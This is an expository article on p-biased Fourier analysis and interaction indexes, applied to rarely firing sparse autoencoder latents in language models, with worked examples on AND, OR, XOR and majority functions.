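# P-biased Fourier analysis for features that are rarely active

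## What are rarely active features, and why is the uniform distribution wrong for them?

Fourier analysis of functions whose inputs are each on or off divides a function's variation into shares from single inputs, pairs of inputs and larger groups. The textbook version assumes that each input is on half the time, independently of the others. The p-biased version replaces one half with any probability p, including a very small one.

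Very small values of p come up in the study of language models. Researchers describe a model's internal state by listing the features active in it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Hebrew script or sycophantic phrasing. There can be a million possible features, of which perhaps a hundred are active at any moment, so each one is nearly always off.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of a few thousand numbers for each token, called the activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than the vector has coordinates, so the concepts have to share coordinates.

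A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network that researchers train to undo the sharing. Write h for the activation. The SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), and then ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first step turns h into a much longer list of numbers z, and the rule σ sets nearly all of them to zero. The second step rebuilds h as ĥ, a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each entry of z. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping the number of non-zero entries small. The early SAEs of 2023 limited that number by penalizing the summed size of the entries. Later designs control it more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest entries, while JumpReLU zeroes each entry that falls below its own learned threshold.

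A latent is one entry of the list, together with its direction. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for a suite of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 3 models, uses the word to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the conceptual features that the model itself may use. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), gives much the same reason. An SAE analysis is supposed to establish whether latents match the model's features, so treating a latent as a feature assumes in advance that they do.

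*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes SAEs as a way of enumerating all the concepts a model may rely on, but argues that each SAE design can find only concepts arranged in certain ways. The enumeration of single latents is well under way. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them, has pages for more than 64 million latents of the Gemma 3 models. Some come from SAEs and others from transcoders, a related kind of network that imitates one part of a layer.

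But a list of latents doesn't explain what the model does with them. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) ask whether adding the individual effects of several latents predicts their joint effect. It may not, even though the decoder is linear, because later layers of the model can make the effects reinforce or suppress one another. A complete account would therefore have to list both the latents and every interaction, meaning every group of latents whose joint effect differs from what its members and smaller subgroups contribute.

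In an illustrative dictionary of m = 1,000,000 latents, 100 fire on a token. The full dictionary has about 500 billion pairs of latents and 1.7 × 10^17 triples (own calculation, as are all figures for this dictionary), but the latents active on one token form only 4,950 pairs. How rarely latents fire determines which of these numbers governs the work of listing interactions.

### How often latents fire

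The firing rate pᵢ of latent i is the fraction of tokens on which that latent is non-zero, written p when all rates are equal. L0 is the average number of latents that are non-zero on one token. The firing rates of all m latents sum to L0, so the mean firing rate is L0 divided by m. An L0 of 100 therefore means a higher mean firing rate in a small dictionary than in a large one. For this reason *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language model pretraining, also reports L0 as a percentage of dictionary size, which is the mean firing rate.

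The SAEs in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 suite (2025) have between 16 thousand and one million latents. Only those for the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, reach one million, and they come with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. Three suites from 2026 are narrower. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16 and 65 thousand latents on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. The Qwen Team (2026) trained TopK SAEs with up to 128 thousand latents in *Qwen-Scope*, with the number of active latents fixed at 50 or 100. Decode Research's SAEs for Gemma 4, displayed on Neuronpedia (2026), have 65 thousand latents.

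| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | Mean firing rate (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues, widest | 1m | 10, 50 or 150 | 0.00001 to 0.00015 |
| Qwen Team, widest | 128K | 100 | 0.0008 |
| Qwen Team, narrowest | 32K | 50 or 100 | 0.0015 or 0.0031 |
| He and colleagues, wide | 65K | 80 or 160 | 0.0012 or 0.0024 |
| He and colleagues, narrow | 16K | 80 or 160 | 0.005 or 0.010 |
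| Illustrative dictionary | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |

The L0 values for McDougall's and He's JumpReLU dictionaries are training targets, and the number of active latents varies from token to token. The illustrative dictionary has p = 0.0001, which is within the range for the million-latent Gemma dictionaries. Its latents are active 8 to 100 times less often than the average latent in the table's 2026 suites.

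Firing rates vary very widely around these averages. McDougall and colleagues measured them on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that most latents fire rarely, with a long tail of frequent ones. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies the most frequent ones. It counts a latent as dense when it fires on more than a tenth of tokens; some fire on as many as half. It mostly uses the first Gemma Scope suite, released in 2024 and trained on Gemma 2. At layer 25 of the 2B model, it reports 114 latents that raise or lower the scores of next tokens starting with a particular letter. One for T fires on 16% of tokens and one for U on 11%. Of the 114, 21 are dense, and these make up 20% of all dense latents at that layer, so the layer has about 105 dense latents. Together, these account for more than ten of the latents active on an average token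 (own calculation).

There is some disagreement about whether SAEs should have dense latents. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace that the dense latents span from the model's activations, and a new SAE trained on the remainder had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense latents reappeared. They conclude that the model itself carries signals that are present on a large share of tokens, such as a token's position in its sentence, although they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty on frequent latents, and an aggressive version of it eliminates every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. The two results don't really conflict, because a penalty can stop any single latent from firing often without removing the frequent signal from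 the model. The signal presumably ends up spread over several rarer latents or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Whether a dictionary has dense latents therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

Frequent latents also carry a good deal of the total activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents and found that the ten most frequently firing latents supply a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. Researchers have begun to build unequal firing frequencies into artificial test data for SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the default firing probability of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−α), a power law like the one that word and concept frequencies follow in natural text.

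A latent's firing rate also depends on the text used to measure it. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) describes a latent that fires at more than fifty positions in one sequence and at none in another. A rate of 0.0001 can mean that a latent fires on one token in every ten thousand, evenly scattered, or that it fires densely in a rare kind of document.

### Functions of on/off latents

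Let xᵢ = 1 when latent i fires on a token and xᵢ = 0 when it does not. The Qwen Team use this reduction to compare benchmarks. They represent each test question by the set of latents with a value above zero at its last token, then measure how much these sets overlap. With m latents, the possible on/off patterns are the corners of an m-dimensional cube.

A Boolean function of latents assigns a value to each pattern. In strict usage the value is also 0 or 1, but the analysis works just as well for any real number, for instance the score that the model gives to a candidate next token. Consider two functions that depend on latents 1 and 2 only:

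f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and g(x) = 5x₁x₂.

Both equal 5 when the two latents fire and 0 when neither does. The first is additive, so switching on latent 1 adds 2 whether or not latent 2 is on. In the second, latent 1 has no effect unless latent 2 is also on, which no sum of single effects can reproduce. Someone who tested latent 1 on texts where latent 2 is off would measure an effect of 2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

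On/off values discard how strongly a latent fires, so one that barely clears its threshold counts the same as one that dominates the activation. Hindupur and colleagues write the JumpReLU rule as a step, which is either on or off, plus a part that grows with the input, and xᵢ keeps only the step. This is a serious loss for some concepts. Hindupur and colleagues cite features whose meaning depends on magnitude. They also cite days of the week, which certain models lay out on a circle in two dimensions, so knowing which latents fire may not reveal the day. The on/off values also omit the reconstruction error, since it belongs to no latent.

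A pattern therefore does not determine what the model does, since two tokens with the same latents on can receive different scores. The natural reading of f(x) is the average score over the tokens that share pattern x, but this average is undefined for a pattern that no token has.

### The uniform cube and the p-biased cube

Measuring how much a function varies, or how much of the variation is due to pairs, requires a probability for each pattern. The uniform distribution on the cube makes all patterns equally likely, which means each latent is on independently with probability 1/2. In the illustrative dictionary, this turns on 500,000 latents on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000/4) = 500. A real token has about 100 latents on, which is almost 1,000 standard deviations below the mean. The probability that a uniform draw has 100 or fewer latents on is below 10^(−300,000).

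An average over the uniform cube therefore covers inputs that the model never receives. If f(x) is the average score over tokens with pattern x, it is undefined on practically every pattern drawn from the uniform cube. We could give it a value by writing the directions of 500,000 latents into the activation and running the rest of the model, but the activation would then be much longer than normal. McDougall and colleagues hold each direction at length 1 during training. If the directions were random and every active latent had strength 1, the sum of 500,000 of them would be about 71 times as long as the sum of 100 (own calculation). We would learn very little about the model's behaviour on text from its response to such a vector.

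The choice of distribution also changes how large an interaction looks. On the uniform cube, the additive function f averages 2.5 and the joint function g averages 1.25, half as much. At p = 0.0001, f averages 0.0005 and g averages 0.00000005, one ten-thousandth as much. Latents 1 and 2 fire together on a quarter of the inputs in the uniform cube, but on average only once in 100 million tokens when they fire independently at this rate.

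The uniform distribution is still appropriate for some purposes. Ma and colleagues take the 16 most strongly active latents on a prompt and keep or remove each with probability 1/2. That probability is reasonable because all 16 start out active and the experiment tests what happens on this prompt when some are removed. It is a poor choice for studying how a function behaves across the text a model processes.

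The first correction is to switch each latent on with probability p instead of 1/2. This gives the p-biased cube, on which a particular pattern with k latents on has probability p^k (1 − p)^(m−k). Setting p = 1/2 gives the uniform cube. With p = 0.0001 and a million latents, the number of active latents has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and roughly 95% of draws have between 80 and 120. If latents fire at different rates, each can have its own pᵢ. For example, if 100 latents in the illustrative dictionary each fire on 15% of tokens, they account for 15 of the 100 active latents on average, and the mean rate of the others drops only from 0.0001 to 0.000085.

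The p-biased cube still assumes that features are independent, but the latents in real dictionaries are not. A TopK SAE has exactly k latents on for every token, whereas the number would vary around k if they were independent. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports a more extreme case in which most latents that fire on over 10% of tokens have a partner that points in the opposite direction, and the two never fire together. If they were independent, they would fire together on more than 1% of tokens. The p-biased cube can match how often each latent fires, but not which latents tend to fire together.

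## How does Fourier analysis work when each feature fires with probability p?

Fourier analysis writes a function of on/off latents as a sum of simple functions, one for each set of latents. These functions must be orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero, so that we can add up the variation due to each set without counting anything twice. In the uniform case, the usual function for a single latent is 2xᵢ − 1, which is +1 when the latent is on and −1 when it is off. At p = 0.0001, this function equals −1 on 99.99% of tokens, and the functions for two different latents agree on 99.98% of tokens, so they are far from orthogonal.

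The biased version fixes this by shifting and rescaling each variable. Mathematicians developed it for other purposes. *A Simple Reduction from a Biased Measure on the Discrete Cube* (2010) mentions that it is needed for random graphs and hardness of approximation, a topic in complexity theory. A random graph has one on/off variable for each possible edge, and p can be very small there too. For example, triangles begin to appear among n points when each edge is present with probability about 1/n (Filmus, 2025, *Introduction to Boolean Analysis*).

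### The biased basis

A latent that fires with probability p has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Write s = √(p(1 − p)) for its standard deviation. The standardised variable is

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − p)/s.

Filmus explains that subtracting the mean makes the functions orthogonal and dividing by the standard deviation gives them all the same size. The result has only two values, which *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions* (2025) gives as √((1 − p)/p) when the latent is on and −√(p/(1 − p)) when it is off. At p = 1/2 these are +1 and −1, as before. In the illustrative dictionary, where a latent fires once in 10,000 tokens, they are about +100 and −0.01.

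For a set S of latents, multiply the standardised variables together:

φ_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} φᵢ(x), with φ_∅ = 1 for the empty set.

For two latents that each fire with probability p = 0.0001, the product is 9,999 when both fire, −1 when exactly one fires, and about 0.0001 when neither does.

These products are orthogonal under the p-biased distribution. Because the latents are independent, the average of φ_S φ_T for any two sets S and T splits into one factor for each latent. A latent in both sets contributes the average of φᵢ², which is 1, and a latent in only one set contributes the average of φᵢ, which is 0. The product therefore averages to 1 if S = T and to 0 otherwise. There are 2^m sets and 2^m on/off patterns, so the products form a basis, and every function of the latents has exactly one expansion in it.

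In the uniform case, each variable is ±1 and its square is 1, so multiplying two basis functions gives another basis function. O'Donnell (2021) cautions in his textbook on Boolean functions that this does not hold in general for biased variables. The square of φᵢ is 1 + ((1 − 2p)/s)φᵢ, and the extra term vanishes only at p = 1/2. At p = 0.0001, the coefficient of φᵢ is almost 100. Proofs and algorithms that rely on the multiplication rule therefore do not carry over to rare latents.

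### Coefficients and shares of variance

Write E for the average over the p-biased distribution. The expansion of f is

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) φ_S(x), where f̂(S) = E[f(x) φ_S(x)].

To get the second formula from the first, we multiply both sides by φ_S and average. Orthogonality removes every term except the one for S. The number f̂(S) is the biased Fourier coefficient of S, and f̂(∅) is the average of f. Every coefficient depends on p, although the notation does not show it.

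Squaring the expansion and averaging removes all the cross terms as well, which leaves Parseval's identity, stated in this form in *A hypercontractive proof of the sharp bound for cancellative pairs* (2026):

E[f²] = Σ_S f̂(S)².

Moving the empty set's term to the other side gives the variance of f as the sum of f̂(S)² over all non-empty sets, so each set S of latents contributes f̂(S)² to the variance. The level-k weight is the sum of these contributions over all sets of k latents. Level 1 covers single latents, and level 2 covers pairs.

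The two functions from the previous section show how the calculation goes. Since xᵢ = p + sφᵢ, we can substitute this into any formula and multiply out:

2x₁ + 3x₂ = 5p + 2sφ₁ + 3sφ₂

5x₁x₂ = 5p² + 5psφ₁ + 5psφ₂ + 5s²φ₁φ₂.

The additive function has no pair term at any p. The joint function has a pair term and a term for each latent alone, because the expected value of the product is higher when either latent is on. At p = 0.0001 the pair's coefficient is 0.0005, against 1.25 at p = 1/2, although the two latents add the same 5 whenever they fire together. A biased coefficient measures how much a set contributes to the variation across all tokens, so it is small when the latents rarely fire.

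Cutting the expansion off after level k gives the polynomial of degree at most k that approximates f with the smallest average squared error. The discarded terms are orthogonal to the kept ones, so adjusting the kept coefficients cannot reduce the error. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, also give the share of the variance that the approximation explains, which is the sum of the weights at levels 1 to k divided by the total variance.

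The features can have different firing rates. If latent i has rate pᵢ, its standardised variable uses pᵢ in place of p and sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) in place of s. The proof of orthogonality still holds, because it uses only independence and the fact that each φᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. Marichal and Mathonet allow different rates, and *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (2020) also gives each variable its own mean and standard deviation. A dense latent that fires on 15% of tokens has standardised values of about +2.4 and −0.4, so it behaves much more like a variable in the uniform case than like a latent that rarely fires. Latents that never fire have to be dropped first, since their standard deviation is zero.

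### A coefficient is an average difference

Biased coefficients also have a direct experimental meaning. The difference of f for latent i compares two patterns that are identical except for that latent:

Δᵢf(x) = f(x with i on) − f(x with i off).

For a pair, take the difference for one latent and then the difference of the result for the other. This gives

Δᵢⱼf(x) = f(both on) − f(only i on) − f(only j on) + f(both off),

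with all other latents fixed as they are in x. It measures how much the effect of latent i changes when latent j comes on. For a larger set S, take the difference once for each member, in any order, and write the result as Δ_S f. The formula that connects this to Fourier analysis is

f̂(S) = s^|S| · E[Δ_S f],

where |S| is the number of latents in S.

We can prove this one latent at a time. With every latent except i held fixed, we average f(x)φᵢ(x) over the two states of xᵢ. The on state has probability p and φᵢ = (1 − p)/s, so f(on) has weight p(1 − p)/s. The off state has probability 1 − p and φᵢ = −p/s, so f(off) has weight −p(1 − p)/s. Since p(1 − p) = s², these weights are s and −s, and the average is s · Δᵢf. Repeating this for each latent in S gives one factor of s and one difference per latent. Averaging over the remaining latents completes the proof. If the rates are unequal, s^|S|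 becomes the product of the sᵢ over i in S.

Filmus derives the same relation by starting from the expansion and taking differences term by term. O'Donnell sets it as an exercise, using variables where "on" is −1, which reverses the sign for sets of odd size.

Dividing by s^|S| therefore removes the effect of rarity and leaves the average difference itself. Marichal and Mathonet call this quantity the weighted Banzhaf interaction index:

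I_p(S) = f̂(S)/s^|S| = E[Δ_S f].

The name comes from game theory, where the latents would be players, the set of active latents would be a coalition, and f would give the coalition's worth. For the joint function 5x₁x₂, the pair's index is 5 at every p. The index of latent 1 alone is 5p, which is 2.5 in the uniform case and 0.0005 in the illustrative dictionary.

The index is zero for any set containing a latent that f ignores. If the latents can be split into two groups so that f is a function of one group plus a function of the other, the index is also zero for any set that includes latents from both groups. An index of zero does not imply that either condition holds, because positive and negative differences can cancel in the average.

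The index is also a regression coefficient. Suppose we fit a score by least squares to a constant, all the latents and all their pairwise products, using unlimited text in which latents fire independently. The coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is then the index of the pair. *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, a later paper by Marichal and Mathonet (2014), proves that a much smaller regression gives the same number. It uses only a constant, the latents in S and their products, so a pair needs four terms (1, xᵢ, xⱼ and xᵢxⱼ) instead of 500 billion. This works because the latents are independent, so the omitted ones are no more or less likely to be on when i and j are.

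The index of S does not depend on the firing rates of the latents inside S. Those rates affect how often the interaction occurs, but its average size depends only on which other latents are on (the background). If the latents fire independently, the background has the same distribution on tokens where every latent in S fires as on tokens where none does.

### The polynomial in on/off variables

There is another way to expand f that does not involve p. Any function of on/off variables is a polynomial in which no variable has a power above 1, since xᵢ² = xᵢ:

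f(x) = Σ_S a(S) ∏_{i∈S} xᵢ.

The number a(S) is the Möbius coefficient of S. Write f(T) for the value of f when exactly the latents in T are on. Then a(S) is the sum of f(T) over all subsets T of S, with a plus sign if |S| − |T| is even and a minus sign if it is odd. For a pair, this is

a({1,2}) = f({1,2}) − f({1}) − f({2}) + f(∅).

In the other direction, f(S) is the sum of a(T) over all subsets T of S. To find the value of f on a token, we add the coefficients of the sets whose features all fire on that token.

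The formula for a({1,2}) gives the pair's difference when every other latent is off. The Möbius coefficient a(S) therefore measures the same difference as the interaction index I_p(S), but on an empty background instead of averaged over typical ones. In the illustrative dictionary, the probability that no latent is on is about 4 × 10^(−44), so the patterns that define a({1,2}) effectively never appear in ordinary text.

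To convert between the expansions, substitute xᵢ = p + sφᵢ into the product for a set T and multiply out. Each latent in T supplies either p or sφᵢ, so the product becomes a sum over the subsets S of T, with the term p^(|T|−|S|) s^|S| φ_S for each. Collecting everything that multiplies φ_S gives

f̂(S) = s^|S| · Σ_{T⊇S} p^(|T|−|S|) a(T).

The sum on the right is I_p(S), and Marichal and Mathonet derive it in this form. A pair's index thus begins with its own Möbius coefficient. Each triple that contains the pair adds its coefficient times p, because the third latent is on with probability p. Each set of four adds its coefficient times p², and so on. The inverse formula has the same shape, with −p in place of p:

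a(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} (−p)^(|T|−|S|) I_p(T).

### One polynomial, expanded around different points

The conversion formula is a Taylor expansion. The polynomial for f is also defined when each xᵢ takes any value between 0 and 1, and this extended function is called the multilinear extension of f. Its value at the point (p, …, p) is the average of f when each latent fires independently with probability p, because the average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages.

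A Taylor expansion rebuilds a function from its value and its derivatives at one point. Usually it has infinitely many terms. Here no variable has a power above 1, so differentiating twice with respect to the same variable gives zero, and the expansion stops:

f(x) = Σ_S I_p(S) ∏_{i∈S} (xᵢ − p).

The index I_p(S) is the derivative of the multilinear extension with respect to each variable in S, evaluated at (p, …, p). Expanding the extension around this point, with each xᵢ − p measured in units of s, gives the biased Fourier expansion. So changing p moves the point around which we expand the polynomial but doesn't change the polynomial.

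At p = 0 the point is the all-off corner of the cube, and the index is a(S). With a fixed number of latents, I_p(S) tends to a(S) as p approaches 0. At p = 1/2 it is the centre of the cube, and the index becomes the ordinary Banzhaf interaction index:

I_B(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} (1/2)^(|T|−|S|) a(T).

This quantity extends the Banzhaf power index, which measures a player's power as the average change the player makes to a coalition's worth, with all coalitions of the other players weighted equally. In the uniform case, s = 1/2, so the quantity equals 2^|S| times the usual Fourier coefficient.

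The Shapley interaction index, another index from game theory, averages I_p(S) over all p from 0 to 1. Marichal and Mathonet therefore interpret it as the index for players who all join with the same unknown probability. For latents, unrealistic values of p dominate this average, because rates below 0.001 make up only a thousandth of the range.

### Majority and selection

Marichal and Mathonet illustrate the effect of p with the majority function of three variables, which is 1 when at least two are on and 0 otherwise:

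f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃.

Each pair has Möbius coefficient 1, and the triple has coefficient −2 to correct for counting three pairs when all the variables are on. The conversion formula gives each pair an index of 1 − 2p.

We can check this for latents 1 and 2. If latent 3 is off, both must be on to give a majority, so their difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If latent 3 is on, either one is enough, so the difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The average is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. At p = 1/2 the two cases cancel and the index is zero, even though the latents interact in both. When latents are rare, latent 3 is off on nearly all tokens, so the index approaches 1.

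| Majority of three (own calculation) | p = 1/2 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Index of a single latent | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Index of a pair | 0 | 0.9998 |
| Index of the triple | −2 | −2 |
| Variance from single latents | 75% | 0.04% |
| Variance from pairs | 0% | 99.95% |
| Variance from the triple | 25% | 0.01% |

Under the uniform distribution, this function is mostly additive, with some three-way interaction and no pair interaction, but on text where the latents are rare, it consists almost entirely of pair interactions. Like the uniform analysis, the Shapley interaction index gives zero for each pair, since 1 − 2p averages to zero for p between 0 and 1.

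In 1 − 2p, p is the firing rate of the third latent. If that latent fired on half of all tokens, as a few dense latents do, the index would be zero even for a pair of rare latents.

The choice of p can also change which single latents seem important. O'Donnell works through a selection function. In on/off variables, it is x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)x₃, which copies latent 2 when latent 1 is on and latent 3 when latent 1 is off. The indexes of latents 2 and 3 are p and 1 − p. Both are 1/2 in the uniform case, but at p = 0.0001 they are 0.0001 and 0.9999, because latent 1 is rarely on. Latent 1 has an index of zero at every p. Its effect appears only in the pairs {1,2} and {1,3}, whose indexes are 1 and −1 at every p because no larger set has a non-zero coefficient.

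### Why the on/off polynomial suits small p

Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2017), in *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas*, study functions under p-biased distributions where p may be very small. They begin by abandoning the Fourier basis because its basis functions depend on p, which makes it "non-canonical". For example, in the sum of latents x₁ + … + x_k, each latent's Möbius coefficient is 1 for any p, but its biased Fourier coefficient is 0.5 in the uniform case and about 0.01 at p = 0.0001.

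They show that if a low-degree polynomial nearly always takes values from a fixed finite list, it is close to a polynomial whose Möbius coefficients come from another fixed finite list. The second list depends on the first and on the degree, but it is the same for every p up to 1/2. No single list would work for biased coefficients, because they shrink as p does.

The on/off polynomial is also easier to evaluate on sparse inputs. A product of on/off variables is zero unless all of them are on, so a token with 100 active latents has at most 4,950 non-zero pair terms. In the biased basis, all 500 billion pair functions are non-zero on every token, although most of their values are tiny.

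Products of on/off variables are not orthogonal, however, so their squared coefficients do not add up to the variance. For example, x₁x₂ can be 1 only when x₁ is 1, and the correlation between the two is √(p/(1 + p)), or 0.58 in the uniform case (own calculation). At p = 0.0001 it falls to 0.01, so for rare latents the overlap between any two terms nearly disappears. But many small overlaps can add up to a large one. The sum of the products x₁xⱼ over all other latents j is x₁ times the number of other active latents, or roughly 100x₁, so it is almost perfectly correlated with x₁.

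### When a million small terms add up

The same accumulation affects the limit in which I_p(S) tends to a(S) as p shrinks and the number of latents stays fixed. In the illustrative dictionary, each coordinate of the point (p, …, p) is very close to zero, but there are a million coordinates, so a typical token is still about 100 latents away from the all-off corner.

A given pair belongs to 999,998 triples. If each triple has a Möbius coefficient of 0.01, together they add 0.0001 × 999,998 × 0.01, or almost exactly 1, to the pair's index. A pair with a Möbius coefficient of −1 would then have an index of about zero, and a pair with no interaction on an empty background would have an index of about 1.

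Larger sets can do this with even smaller coefficients. The number of ways to add r latents to the pair, multiplied by p^r, is about 100^r/r!, which is also the average number of groups of r other latents active on a token. That is 100 for one added latent, 5,000 for two and about 167,000 for three. A coefficient of 0.0002 on every set of four that contains the pair would therefore also shift the pair's index by 1.

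This happens only if the small coefficients tend to have the same sign. With random signs, a million triple coefficients of size 0.01 typically change the pair's index by about 0.001. The interaction would still vary by around 0.1 from token to token, depending on which other latents are active, but this variation would average out.

A consistent sign is plausible in a language model because most models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer's computation, so each additional active latent slightly weakens the effects of the others. The Möbius coefficient and the index are then both correct, but the index describes the pair's interaction on real tokens. A single triple can also have a large effect on the index if its third member is dense. If that latent fires on 15% of tokens, the triple contributes 0.15 times its coefficient, as much as 1,500 triples with the same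 coefficient whose third members each fire on 0.01% of tokens.

The polynomials in Dinur and colleagues' theorem avoid the problem because they have a bounded branching factor, meaning that at most (C/p)^r non-zero terms extend any given set by r variables, for some constant C. Multiplying this bound by p^r gives C^r, which doesn't depend on the number of latents. At p = 0.0001, a pair could belong to at most 10,000C triples with non-zero coefficients, which for small C is far fewer than a million. But the theorem concerns functions that nearly always take values from a fixed finite list. A model's score for a next token can be any real number, so we can't infer from the theorem that the model's interactions are limited in this way.

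## How do degree and influence change when features are rare?

The degree of a function is the size of the largest set of latents that has a non-zero coefficient. The sum 2x₁ + 3x₂ has degree 1, and the product 5x₁x₂ has degree 2. A function has the same degree whether its latents fire on half of all tokens or on one in 10,000, but the firing rate changes how the variance divides among the levels. For a function that is 1 when exactly one of two latents fires, the pair interaction accounts for all of the variance at p = 1/2 but only 0.02% at p = 0.0001, where single latents account for the other 99.98%.

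### Exact degree does not depend on p

The formula that converts Möbius coefficients into biased ones shows why degree stays the same:

f̂(S) = s^|S| · Σ_{T⊇S} p^(|T|−|S|) a(T).

Let d be the size of the largest set with a non-zero Möbius coefficient. If S has more than d members, every term in the formula for f̂(S) is zero. If S has exactly d members, only the a(S) term remains, so f̂(S) = s^d a(S). For any p strictly between 0 and 1, s is positive, so f̂(S) is non-zero exactly when a(S) is. Every biased expansion therefore has the same degree as the on/off polynomial.

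O'Donnell reaches the same conclusion by defining degree without an expansion, as the smallest k for which f is a sum of functions that each depend on at most k variables. This definition doesn't involve probabilities, so degree stays the same when latents fire at different rates.

Exact degree is a crude measure because a tiny coefficient counts as much as a large one. It can also be the same for functions that behave very differently. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) notes that AND is much easier to compute than XOR on the same number of bits, although both have the same degree. The study therefore also sorts functions by their total influence.

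### How the variance of AND, OR and XOR divides among levels

The AND of k latents is the product x₁x₂…x_k, which is 1 when all k fire. Substituting xᵢ = p + sφᵢ turns it into a product of k factors, each equal to p + sφᵢ. To get the term for a set of j latents, we take sφᵢ from j of the factors and p from the other k − j. The coefficient is p^(k−j) s^j. Since s² = p(1 − p), its square is

p^(2k−2j) · p^j (1 − p)^j = p^k · (1 − p)^j p^(k−j).

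There are C(k, j) sets of j latents, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from k. The level-j weight of AND is therefore

p^k · C(k, j) (1 − p)^j p^(k−j).

The factor p^k is the average of f², which equals the sum of all the squared coefficients, including the constant term. Dividing the squared coefficients by p^k gives a probability distribution over sets. Each of the k latents is included independently with probability 1 − p, so the set's size is binomial. When p is small, the set nearly always includes all k latents.

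Suppose each latent is active independently with probability p. At p = 1/2, the AND of two latents has a quarter of its Fourier weight (the sum of its squared coefficients) on the constant term, half on the two single-latent terms and a quarter on the pair term. At p = 0.0001, the pair term has 99.98% of the weight. For the AND of five latents, the share at level 5, which is the term containing all five, rises from 3% at p = 1/2 to 99.95% at p = 0.0001.

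We leave out the constant term when computing shares of the variance. The AND of two latents has a level-2 share of (1 − p)²/(1 − p²) = (1 − p)/(1 + p).

OR is 1 when at least one latent fires. For two latents it is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, or 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). The product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is the AND of "latent 1 is off" and "latent 2 is off", each of which has probability 1 − p. Subtracting this product from 1 changes the constant term and flips the signs of the other coefficients, but their squares stay the same. Replacing p with 1 − p in the result for AND therefore gives OR's level-2 share, p/(2 − p).

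XOR is 1 when exactly one of the two latents fires, so it equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. It is 1 with probability q = 2p(1 − p), and its variance is q(1 − q). The pair's coefficient is −2s² = −q, so the level-2 weight is q², and the level-2 share of the variance is q/(1 − q).

| Level-2 share of variance (own calculation) | Formula | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | (1 − p)/(1 + p) | 0.333 | 0.818 | 0.998 |
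| OR | p/(2 − p) | 0.333 | 0.053 | 0.0005 |
| XOR | q/(1 − q) | 1 | 0.220 | 0.002 |

The pair of latents accounts for the same share of variance in AND and OR in the uniform case, but for very different shares when latents are rare. At p = 0.001, exactly one of the two latents fires on about 2 tokens in 1,000, and both fire on one token in a million. OR, XOR and the sum x₁ + x₂ differ only when both fire, so OR and XOR are almost additive. AND is non-zero only when both fire, so nearly all its variance is due to the pair.

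These shares are fractions of each function's total variance, so they don't show how large that variance is. At p = 0.001, AND has a variance of about 0.000001 and OR about 0.002. An interaction can therefore account for nearly all of one function's variance and still contribute very little to the variance of a larger function that includes that function.

XOR of more than two latents, also called parity, is 1 when an odd number of them fire. Its weights also follow a binomial distribution (own calculation). Let yᵢ = 1 − 2xᵢ, which is −1 when latent i fires and 1 otherwise. For k latents, the product of the yᵢ is 1 minus twice the parity, so both have the same share of variance at each level. Each factor is yᵢ = (1 − 2p) − 2sφᵢ, and the squares of 1 − 2p and 2s add up to 1. The product's weights by level therefore follow a binomial distribution with k trials and success probability 4p(1 −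 p). At p = 1/2, this probability is 1 and all the weight is at level k. At p = 0.0001, it is 0.0004, and the parity of ten latents has 99.8% of its variance at level 1.

This change affects how neural networks learn. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) cites earlier work in which gradient descent learned parities more easily from biased inputs than from uniform ones. This happens because the bias turns one high-degree term into a staircase, a sum that includes lower-degree terms. The network's first layer can use the lower-degree terms to detect the relevant variables. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) prove in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* that the order of the examples can matter too. In their setting, a two-layer network that sees sparse inputs first can learn parities of large degree, while networks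 that see the same mixture of inputs in random order need more training steps.

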